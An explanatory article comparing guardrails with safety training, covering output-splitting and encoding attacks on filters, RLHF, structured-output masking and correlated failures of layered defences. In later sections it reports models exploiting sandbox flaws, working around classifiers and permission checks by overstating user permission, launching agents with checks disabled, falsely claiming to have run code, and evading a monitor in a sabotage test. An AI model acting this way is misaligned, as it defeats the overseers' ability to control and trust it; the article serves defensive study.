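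Two failures in a million uses may look excellent in a report on average performance, and a test on ordinary messages might find none. The attackers' 2% success rate can also change quickly. If someone publishes a method that works half the time and all the attackers use it, the airline should expect 50 failures with the same guard and the same number of attackers.

These numbers are assumptions, and the calculation also applies to decidable policies if the guard has gaps. A sound guard would reduce $\sigma$ to zero, but one attacker's failure doesn't prove that a guard is sound. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend specifying a tolerated error rate for rules about meaning or effect, along with the kinds of use and attacker for which that rate should hold.

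### Permitted answers that combine into a forbidden one

The theorem about guards treats each output separately. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) describe attacks they call Mosaic Prompting, which spread a forbidden output over several permitted ones.

Suppose an airline's guard blocks every answer that contains a valid 16-digit card number. A user can ask for the number four digits at a time. Each answer passes, and the user can put the four answers together. The airline could have the guard record the digits it has already let through, as a monitor records actions. But the user could then continue from another account, unless the record covers all accounts.

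Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a model's ability to follow instructions makes it impossible to censor outputs by meaning. For example, a user could ask the model to replace each digit in its answer with a letter, and then decode the answer themselves. The guard would receive only letters. Even if it could detect this code, the user could choose another.

This attack works on short answers too. The result that an exact guard exists whenever there is a length limit does not rule this out, because that result applies only to a fixed set of forbidden strings. Here, whether a string is forbidden depends on which codes the user can read, and almost any string of letters could stand for a card number in some code.

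Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security instead of trying to train better detectors. This can be simple for card numbers, because no question or code can extract a full number that the system never gave the assistant. It is harder for knowledge the model acquired in training, because there is no single record to withhold.

### Filters that exist but take too long to run

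A problem can be decidable without having an algorithm fast enough to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an efficient filter may not exist even where an exact one does. Their result covers filters on both prompts and answers.

Encryption roughly illustrates how this can happen. Suppose a user and a model share a secret 128-bit key that the filter doesn't have. The user sends an encrypted request, and the model decrypts it and answers. The filter could try every key, but there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ of them, which would take around $10^{19}$ years at a trillion keys per second. The filter could instead block all text it can't read, but people can also hide messages in ordinary-looking sentences.

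The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. Most cryptographers believe this, and much of online security relies on it, but nobody has proved it. The second is that the filter treats the model as a "black box", without access to its internal workings. Anthropic's linear probe doesn't meet this assumption because it reads the activations of the model it protects.

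Ball and colleagues show mathematically that no efficient filter can be guaranteed to work in every case. They conclude that developers can't make a model safe by leaving its judgement to separate filters, which is broader than their proof supports. The proof doesn't show how often real users can get past a filter or how much a filter reduces harm in ordinary use.

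## How do guardrails compare with training the model?

A guardrail leaves the model's weights unchanged, while training changes them so that unwanted answers become less probable. Developers usually do both, so most published results measure their combined effect. Two cases allow a cleaner comparison. OpenAI measured how often a model followed a required format with training alone and then with a mask added, and Anthropic sells one model as two products with different safeguards.

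### How training makes unsafe answers rarer

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models in 2022. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns from their choices to give each answer a score, called a reward. The developers then adjust the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

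Let $P(w)$ be the probability of answer $w$ before this training, $r(w)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The distribution that best balances reward against penalty is

$$q(w) = \frac{P(w)\,e^{r(w)/\beta}}{\sum_v P(v)\,e^{r(v)/\beta}}$$

Real training only approximates this formula, which multiplies the probability of an answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. That factor is never zero for a finite reward, whereas a mask multiplies the probability of a forbidden token by zero.

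Suppose the airline's assistant promises a forbidden refund in 20% of conversations of a certain kind, and these promises score 2 points lower than permitted answers. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of such a promise by $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018, and the rate falls to 0.46%. But the people who compare answers may not know the fare rules and may prefer the friendly promise. If such promises score 1 point higher than permitted answers, the same training raises the rate from 20% to 65%.

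Later methods mostly change where the reward comes from.

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and the developers train it on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace human judgements of harmfulness. Constitutional Classifiers also rely on written principles, but use them to train a separate guard rather than the model that writes the answers.

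OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, divide the desired behaviour into small true-or-false statements, such as "the answer contains a brief apology" or "the answer lectures the user". A language model labels each statement as true or false for a given answer, and a weighted sum of the labels becomes part of the reward. Developers can change a rule without collecting new human ratings, but they still have to retrain the model.

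Deliberative alignment, also from OpenAI in 2024, teaches a reasoning model the text of the safety policy. The developers first put the policy in the prompt and have the model reason about it before answering. They then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model on this reasoning and the answers, so it learns to recall the relevant rules. In a further stage, a judge model that can read the policy supplies the reward.

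OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions with GPT-5 in 2025. The reward depends on how safe and helpful the answer is, instead of on whether the model correctly refused a bad request, so a model can get a reward for the harmless part of an answer. This suits questions that a curious person and a criminal might ask in the same words.

Partial answers can also go wrong. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 tended to refuse an explicit request but then add related practical details. In one case it declined to give an injection dose but described how to make the injection safer. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) counts many such answers as failures, even when they discourage drug use.

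The tests covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran them without the classifiers and other safeguards normally used with the model. The results therefore show what training achieves alone, through the programming interface (API), and what it achieves together with the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai.

| Model | Harmless answers to harmful requests, API | The same, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | The same, claude.ai |
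| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Out of 1,000 harmful requests, Fable 5.1 gave some help with about 53 through the API but only about 5 on claude.ai. The system prompt therefore prevented roughly nine in ten failures without any change to the weights. The harmless requests all touched on sensitive subjects, so the model probably refuses everyday questions less often.

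Fable 5.1 is the newest model in the table and has the lowest score for harmful requests through the API. A newer model can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

### How training makes false answers rarer

Developers can reward a model for claims that a source supports. They sample several answers to a question, split each into claims, check the claims against a reference text and favour the answer with the largest share of supported claims. The model may learn to write less, because a short answer contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

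They can also reward it for admitting that it doesn't know. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - c(1-p)$$

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $c$ points, answering has an expected score above zero only if the chance of being right, $p$, is greater than $c/(1+c)$. With no penalty, any guess that might be right raises the expected score. A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 points raises this to 90%. In 2025 Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues argued that most tests of language models have no such penalty and so encourage developers to build models that guess. The penalty works well only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

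Anthropic reports results on AA-Omniscience, which tests a model on 41 topics without access to search or documents and subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, averaged 0.57 points per question, so it answered at most 21.5% of the questions wrongly. It scored slightly below the earlier Mythos 5, a difference within the margin of error, but it abstained less often and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

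Similar scores can therefore hide a change that matters to a company. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly, gets 10% wrong and doesn't answer 20%, while another answers 75% correctly, gets 15% wrong and doesn't answer 10%. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, both average 0.60 points, although the second makes 50% more mistakes. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, which may be closer to what a wrong promise costs an airline, the first scores 0.40 and the second 0.30.

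Abstention training addresses cases where a model lacks the answer, but a model can also contradict what it has learned. The MASK test first establishes what a model treats as true, then pressures it to claim the opposite. Mythos 5.1 did so more often than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview in April 2026. When a system prompt told it to support a conspiracy theory, such as a faked moon landing, its written reasoning described the claim as false but the request as low in harm.

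In another case, an early version of the model wrote a new computer opponent for a game and reported that one strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no tool for running code in that conversation. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims about finished work than earlier Claude models, but a guardrail can stop such claims outright. Software keeps a record of every tool call, so the airline can block the message "I have cancelled your ticket" unless the record contains a successful cancellation.

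### Valid JSON by training and by masking

In August 2024 OpenAI measured how reliably its models followed complex JSON schemas (*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024). The older `gpt-4-0613` followed them in less than 40% of cases. The newer `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which OpenAI had trained to understand such schemas, reached 93%, and 100% when OpenAI added constrained decoding.

The gain from 40% to 93% reflects both this training and other differences between the two models. The last step is a much cleaner comparison because only the mask changed. For a developer who makes 10,000 calls a day, the mask prevents about 700 malformed answers daily.

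Despite the guarantee, OpenAI says the answer may not fit the schema if the model refuses an unsafe request, reaches the token limit, or makes several function calls in parallel. OpenAI's engine supports only part of the JSON Schema standard, and it rejected most of the largest schemas in Geng and colleagues' tests.

Training is still useful when a mask guarantees the format. As the five-bit example showed, a mask distorts the choice between valid answers most when it removes a lot of probability. If a model is already likely to write valid JSON, the mask removes less of the probability. Tuccio and colleagues' GrammarRL applied the same idea by training a model on the grammar that would later constrain its output.

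### One model sold as two products

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, so any difference in their behaviour must come from the software and instructions around them.

| | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use it | Everyone | Vetted people and organisations |
| Life-science safeguards | Full | Relaxed for verified users |
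| Cybersecurity safeguards | Full | Relaxed for approved work; a wider verification programme is planned |
| Flagged cybersecurity request | An older model usually takes over | Goes ahead where the safeguard is off |

Mythos 5.1 is for now available only to certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Its safeguards are relaxed for particular subjects. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with all their safeguards in place except Mythos 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers.

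The cybersecurity safeguard for Fable 5.1 uses a probe followed by a classifier, like Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers. If the safeguard flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic used the same arrangement in June for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists biology, chemistry and "distillation" (using a model's answers to train a rival) among the other subjects that caused a switch to the older model.

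With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in a version of the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic published no such figure for Fable 5.1, because the classifiers fired consistently in all its tests of cyber skills and the product then performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Training had not removed the ability, so the large difference in what users can do with the two products comes from the classifiers.

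Guardrails also block harmless work. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin because of the model's skills, and expects it to block more legitimate requests than Opus 5 does, though far fewer than Fable 5 did at its launch. The company also changed a rule so that Fable 5.1 may look for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from.

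This arrangement lets Anthropic treat a verified laboratory differently from an anonymous user, which is hard to achieve through training because a model can read a user's claim to be a security researcher but can't check it. Mythos 5.1 accepted unverified claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. A verification programme can check the person's identity before the conversation starts, much as the airline takes the customer number from the login instead of the chat.

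Both products include the same safety training, so the release doesn't show how well the guardrails would work without it. Anthropic also ran most of the tests itself.

### The two approaches side by side

The figures in this table come from different tests, so they show rough sizes and not a ranking.

| | Training | Symbolic guardrail | Neural guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantee for a single action | None | Exact for the coded rule, if every action passes through the check | None |
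| Cases nobody foresaw | Often handles them, with unpredictable gaps | Blocks them only if it denies everything not on a list | Often handles those that resemble its training data |
| Wrongful refusals | 0% to 1.5% of sensitive but harmless requests (Claude models, 2026) | Depends on how well the rule fits | At most 0.05% of traffic (Constitutional Classifiers++) |
| Changing a rule | New training | New code or schema | New policy text for a judge model, new training for a classifier |
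| Cost per request | Little, unless the model reasons for longer | 0.1 milliseconds per token for one JSON mask | About 1% of the model's own compute for Anthropic's probe system |
| Who can remove it | Anyone who holds the weights and can retrain the model | Anyone who controls the software around the model | The same |

The strength of a guarantee matters most where a single failure does serious harm. If 99.53% of a model's answers are harmless, someone who sends 1,000 different harmful requests should still expect a few to succeed. The ownership check applies the same rule to every attempt to cancel a stranger's ticket. But if the programmer forgot to add the check to one route to the booking database, it fails every time someone uses that route.

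Training has its clearest advantage in cases nobody anticipated. Anthropic has found that when a task is impossible within a model's sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs, the model sometimes looks for holes in it. In one external test, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in the sandbox to read files it shouldn't have reached. A programmer can't write a rule for an unknown flaw, but training can make a model less inclined to look for one. Mythos 5.1 tried to reach resources outside its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5. Code can also cover unforeseen cases by denying every action that no rule permits, but this blocks any useful action the programmer didn't think of.

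Two systems with the same rate of wrongful refusal can cause very different amounts of trouble. A model trained to be cautious can explain its refusal or offer a safer alternative, while a classifier usually ends the answer or hands it to a weaker model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), criticises many evaluations for reporting how many attacks a guardrail stops but leaving out wrongful blocks and running costs.

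They propose measuring the extra delay by timing the whole system with and without the guardrail:

$$\text{extra delay} = T_{\text{guardrail and model}} - T_{\text{model}}$$

They measure memory the same way, by comparing peak use on the graphics processors. Training usually adds nothing to either figure, since the finished model is the same size as before. Deliberative alignment is a partial exception, because the model may write many more tokens of reasoning before it answers.

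Updating a format rule can take seconds. OpenAI said in 2024 that most new schemas took less than 10 seconds to prepare on first use, and complex ones up to a minute. Changing the weights takes much longer and can have unintended effects on other behaviour. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the share of harmless answers through the API fell from 97.09% to 94.67% and the MASK result also got worse, though Anthropic presumably intended neither. A company that relies on trained behaviour therefore has to repeat its tests with every new version, whereas its own checks on tool calls stay the same.

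A user can sometimes get around trained refusals through clever wording but can't delete them. A company that rents a model through an API can switch off the guardrails it added but not those that the vendor runs. Someone who obtains the weights can run the model without the vendor's guardrails and weaken its trained refusals by training it on examples of harmful requests being answered. This doesn't always remove trained behaviour completely. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models without safeguards for testing, and these still declined a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic's measures against biological and chemical weapons include both real-time classifiers and protection against theft of the weights.

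An agent may also get around a guardrail without outside help. While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. It did these things to finish the user's task, and they occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean almost 100 cases in a million outputs. Permission checks need to run where the agent can't switch them off, and training should make it less likely to try.

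### Which should come first?

Hong and colleagues argue for symbolic enforcement wherever someone can write the rule. If a single incident, such as a leaked patient database, could seriously damage a company, it needs to know whether it can rule out certain actions, even when someone attacks the system. Better models commit fewer violations, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o on the airline tasks, but no series of good results proves that the next action will be safe. Most of the checks are also simple.

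The usual reply is that this works only for a narrow set of systems. Hong and colleagues limit their claim to agents that work in one domain and have few tools and a written policy. Even for the airline, code that decides who may cancel a ticket doesn't help a passenger who writes that they feel suicidal after a cancelled flight.

That passenger's case is a good argument for putting training first. Most harm depends on meaning and context, and nobody can list in advance all the sentences that would make things worse. A well-trained model can respond sensibly in seven languages to a situation that no policy mentions. Training also determines what the model tries to do, and so how often the guardrails are needed. Ball and colleagues' proof about filters partly supports this position.

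Trained behaviour varies with the instructions and from one version to the next. The same weights failed on 5.3% of harmful requests without a system prompt and on 0.5% with one. A developer who builds on the API gets the higher failure rate unless they write good instructions. A better grasp of meaning also doesn't help with facts that aren't in the conversation, such as who owns ticket 417. When a simple database query can answer the question, it makes little sense to rely on the model's judgement.

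Large developers use several layers of protection. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that it strengthened its protections because the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. Wang and colleagues state formally that a jailbreak succeeds only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model produces harmful content. Imperfect layers can therefore still prevent a jailbreak, as long as they don't all fail on the same request. How much they reduce the risk depends on how often they all fail together.

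### Do two layers multiply safety?

Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful requests and a guardrail also misses 5%. If the two errors are independent, both happen on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%, of requests. In general, the rate is

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \Pr(\text{model fails}) \times \Pr(\text{guardrail fails} \mid \text{model fails})$$

The last term is the guardrail's miss rate on the requests that got past the model, which may be much higher than 5%. If the two layers each miss 5%, their combined miss rate could be anything from 0% to 5%. It equals $0.0025 + 0.0475\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors.

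| Correlation between the errors | Requests that get past both layers |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the failure rate. The layers' failures can be correlated even if neither layer affects the other, because some requests are hard for both. For example, if 10% of harmful requests are well disguised, and each layer misses 41% of these and 1% of the rest, each layer still misses 5% overall. But 0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 1.7% of harmful requests get past both layers, about seven times as many as multiplying the two miss rates would suggest. An attacker who always uses the disguise succeeds 17% of the time.

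Tests of Fable 5.1's safeguards showed that a disguised task can get past both the model's training and the classifiers. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on known security flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and no working attack that used Fable 5.1 alone. Requests that stated the goal failed. In 10 sessions, though, the testers split the task into requests that were each harmless and permitted, so neither the model nor the classifiers detected the overall goal. Four of these sessions led to a working attack, each time with a weaker model supplying critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well alone, so the practical harm may be small. But a second classifier reading the same conversation would also have missed the goal.

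Two older results give success rates with and without a guardrail, which allow a rough estimate of the conditional miss rate, or how often the guardrail misses a harmful request that also gets past the model. The rate was about one in seven for the checks that Rebedea and colleagues tested and about one in 20 for the first Constitutional Classifiers. Neither result shows whether the guardrail did better on the requests that the model refused by itself. To measure the correlation between the two layers' misses, researchers would have to publish each layer's verdict on every request. Wang and colleagues at least report the share of attacks that pass the guardrail separately from the share that end in a harmful answer.

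A monitor can miss a large share of the harmful tasks a model completes when the model tries to avoid detection. In a test called LinuxArena, Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to do ordinary computer work and secretly complete a harmful task. Claude Opus 4.8 monitored everything Mythos 5.1 wrote. With extended reasoning switched off, Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful task in about half of its attempts and escaped detection while doing so in about 22% of all attempts. The monitor therefore missed more than 40% of the completed harmful tasks. Anthropic had searched for instructions that would make detection as hard as possible, so this result is close to a worst case and is weak evidence about normal use.

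Models from the same family may share other weaknesses. Anthropic had Claude models grade records of bad behaviour that were labelled as coming from either Claude or another company's model. Mythos 5.1 graded the same record 0.1 points more leniently on a 10-point scale when the label said Claude, a difference too small to matter much on its own. The test changed only the label, so it wouldn't detect larger common errors that shared training data could cause.

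One layer can also interfere with another. A strict mask for a JSON answer would prevent the model from writing a refusal, which would disable part of its safety training. OpenAI avoided this by letting the model refuse outside the schema and marking the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic's fallback, in which a classifier switches a conversation to an older model, has a similar side effect. The older model is less capable of causing serious harm but behaves slightly worse on several measures of safety.

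Layers that use different information should share fewer mistakes, as Anthropic's pairing of a probe with a text classifier suggests. A symbolic check can reduce shared mistakes further because it doesn't depend on the message's wording. If the ownership check is correct and covers every route to a cancellation, its miss rate and the combined miss rate for that rule are both zero, even when a cleverly worded message causes both the model and a judge to err.

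Each added layer can also cause more wrongful refusals, as the example with several detectors showed. A second judge that makes the same errors as the first helps the airline least, because it catches almost nothing new but still adds delay and cost to every conversation.
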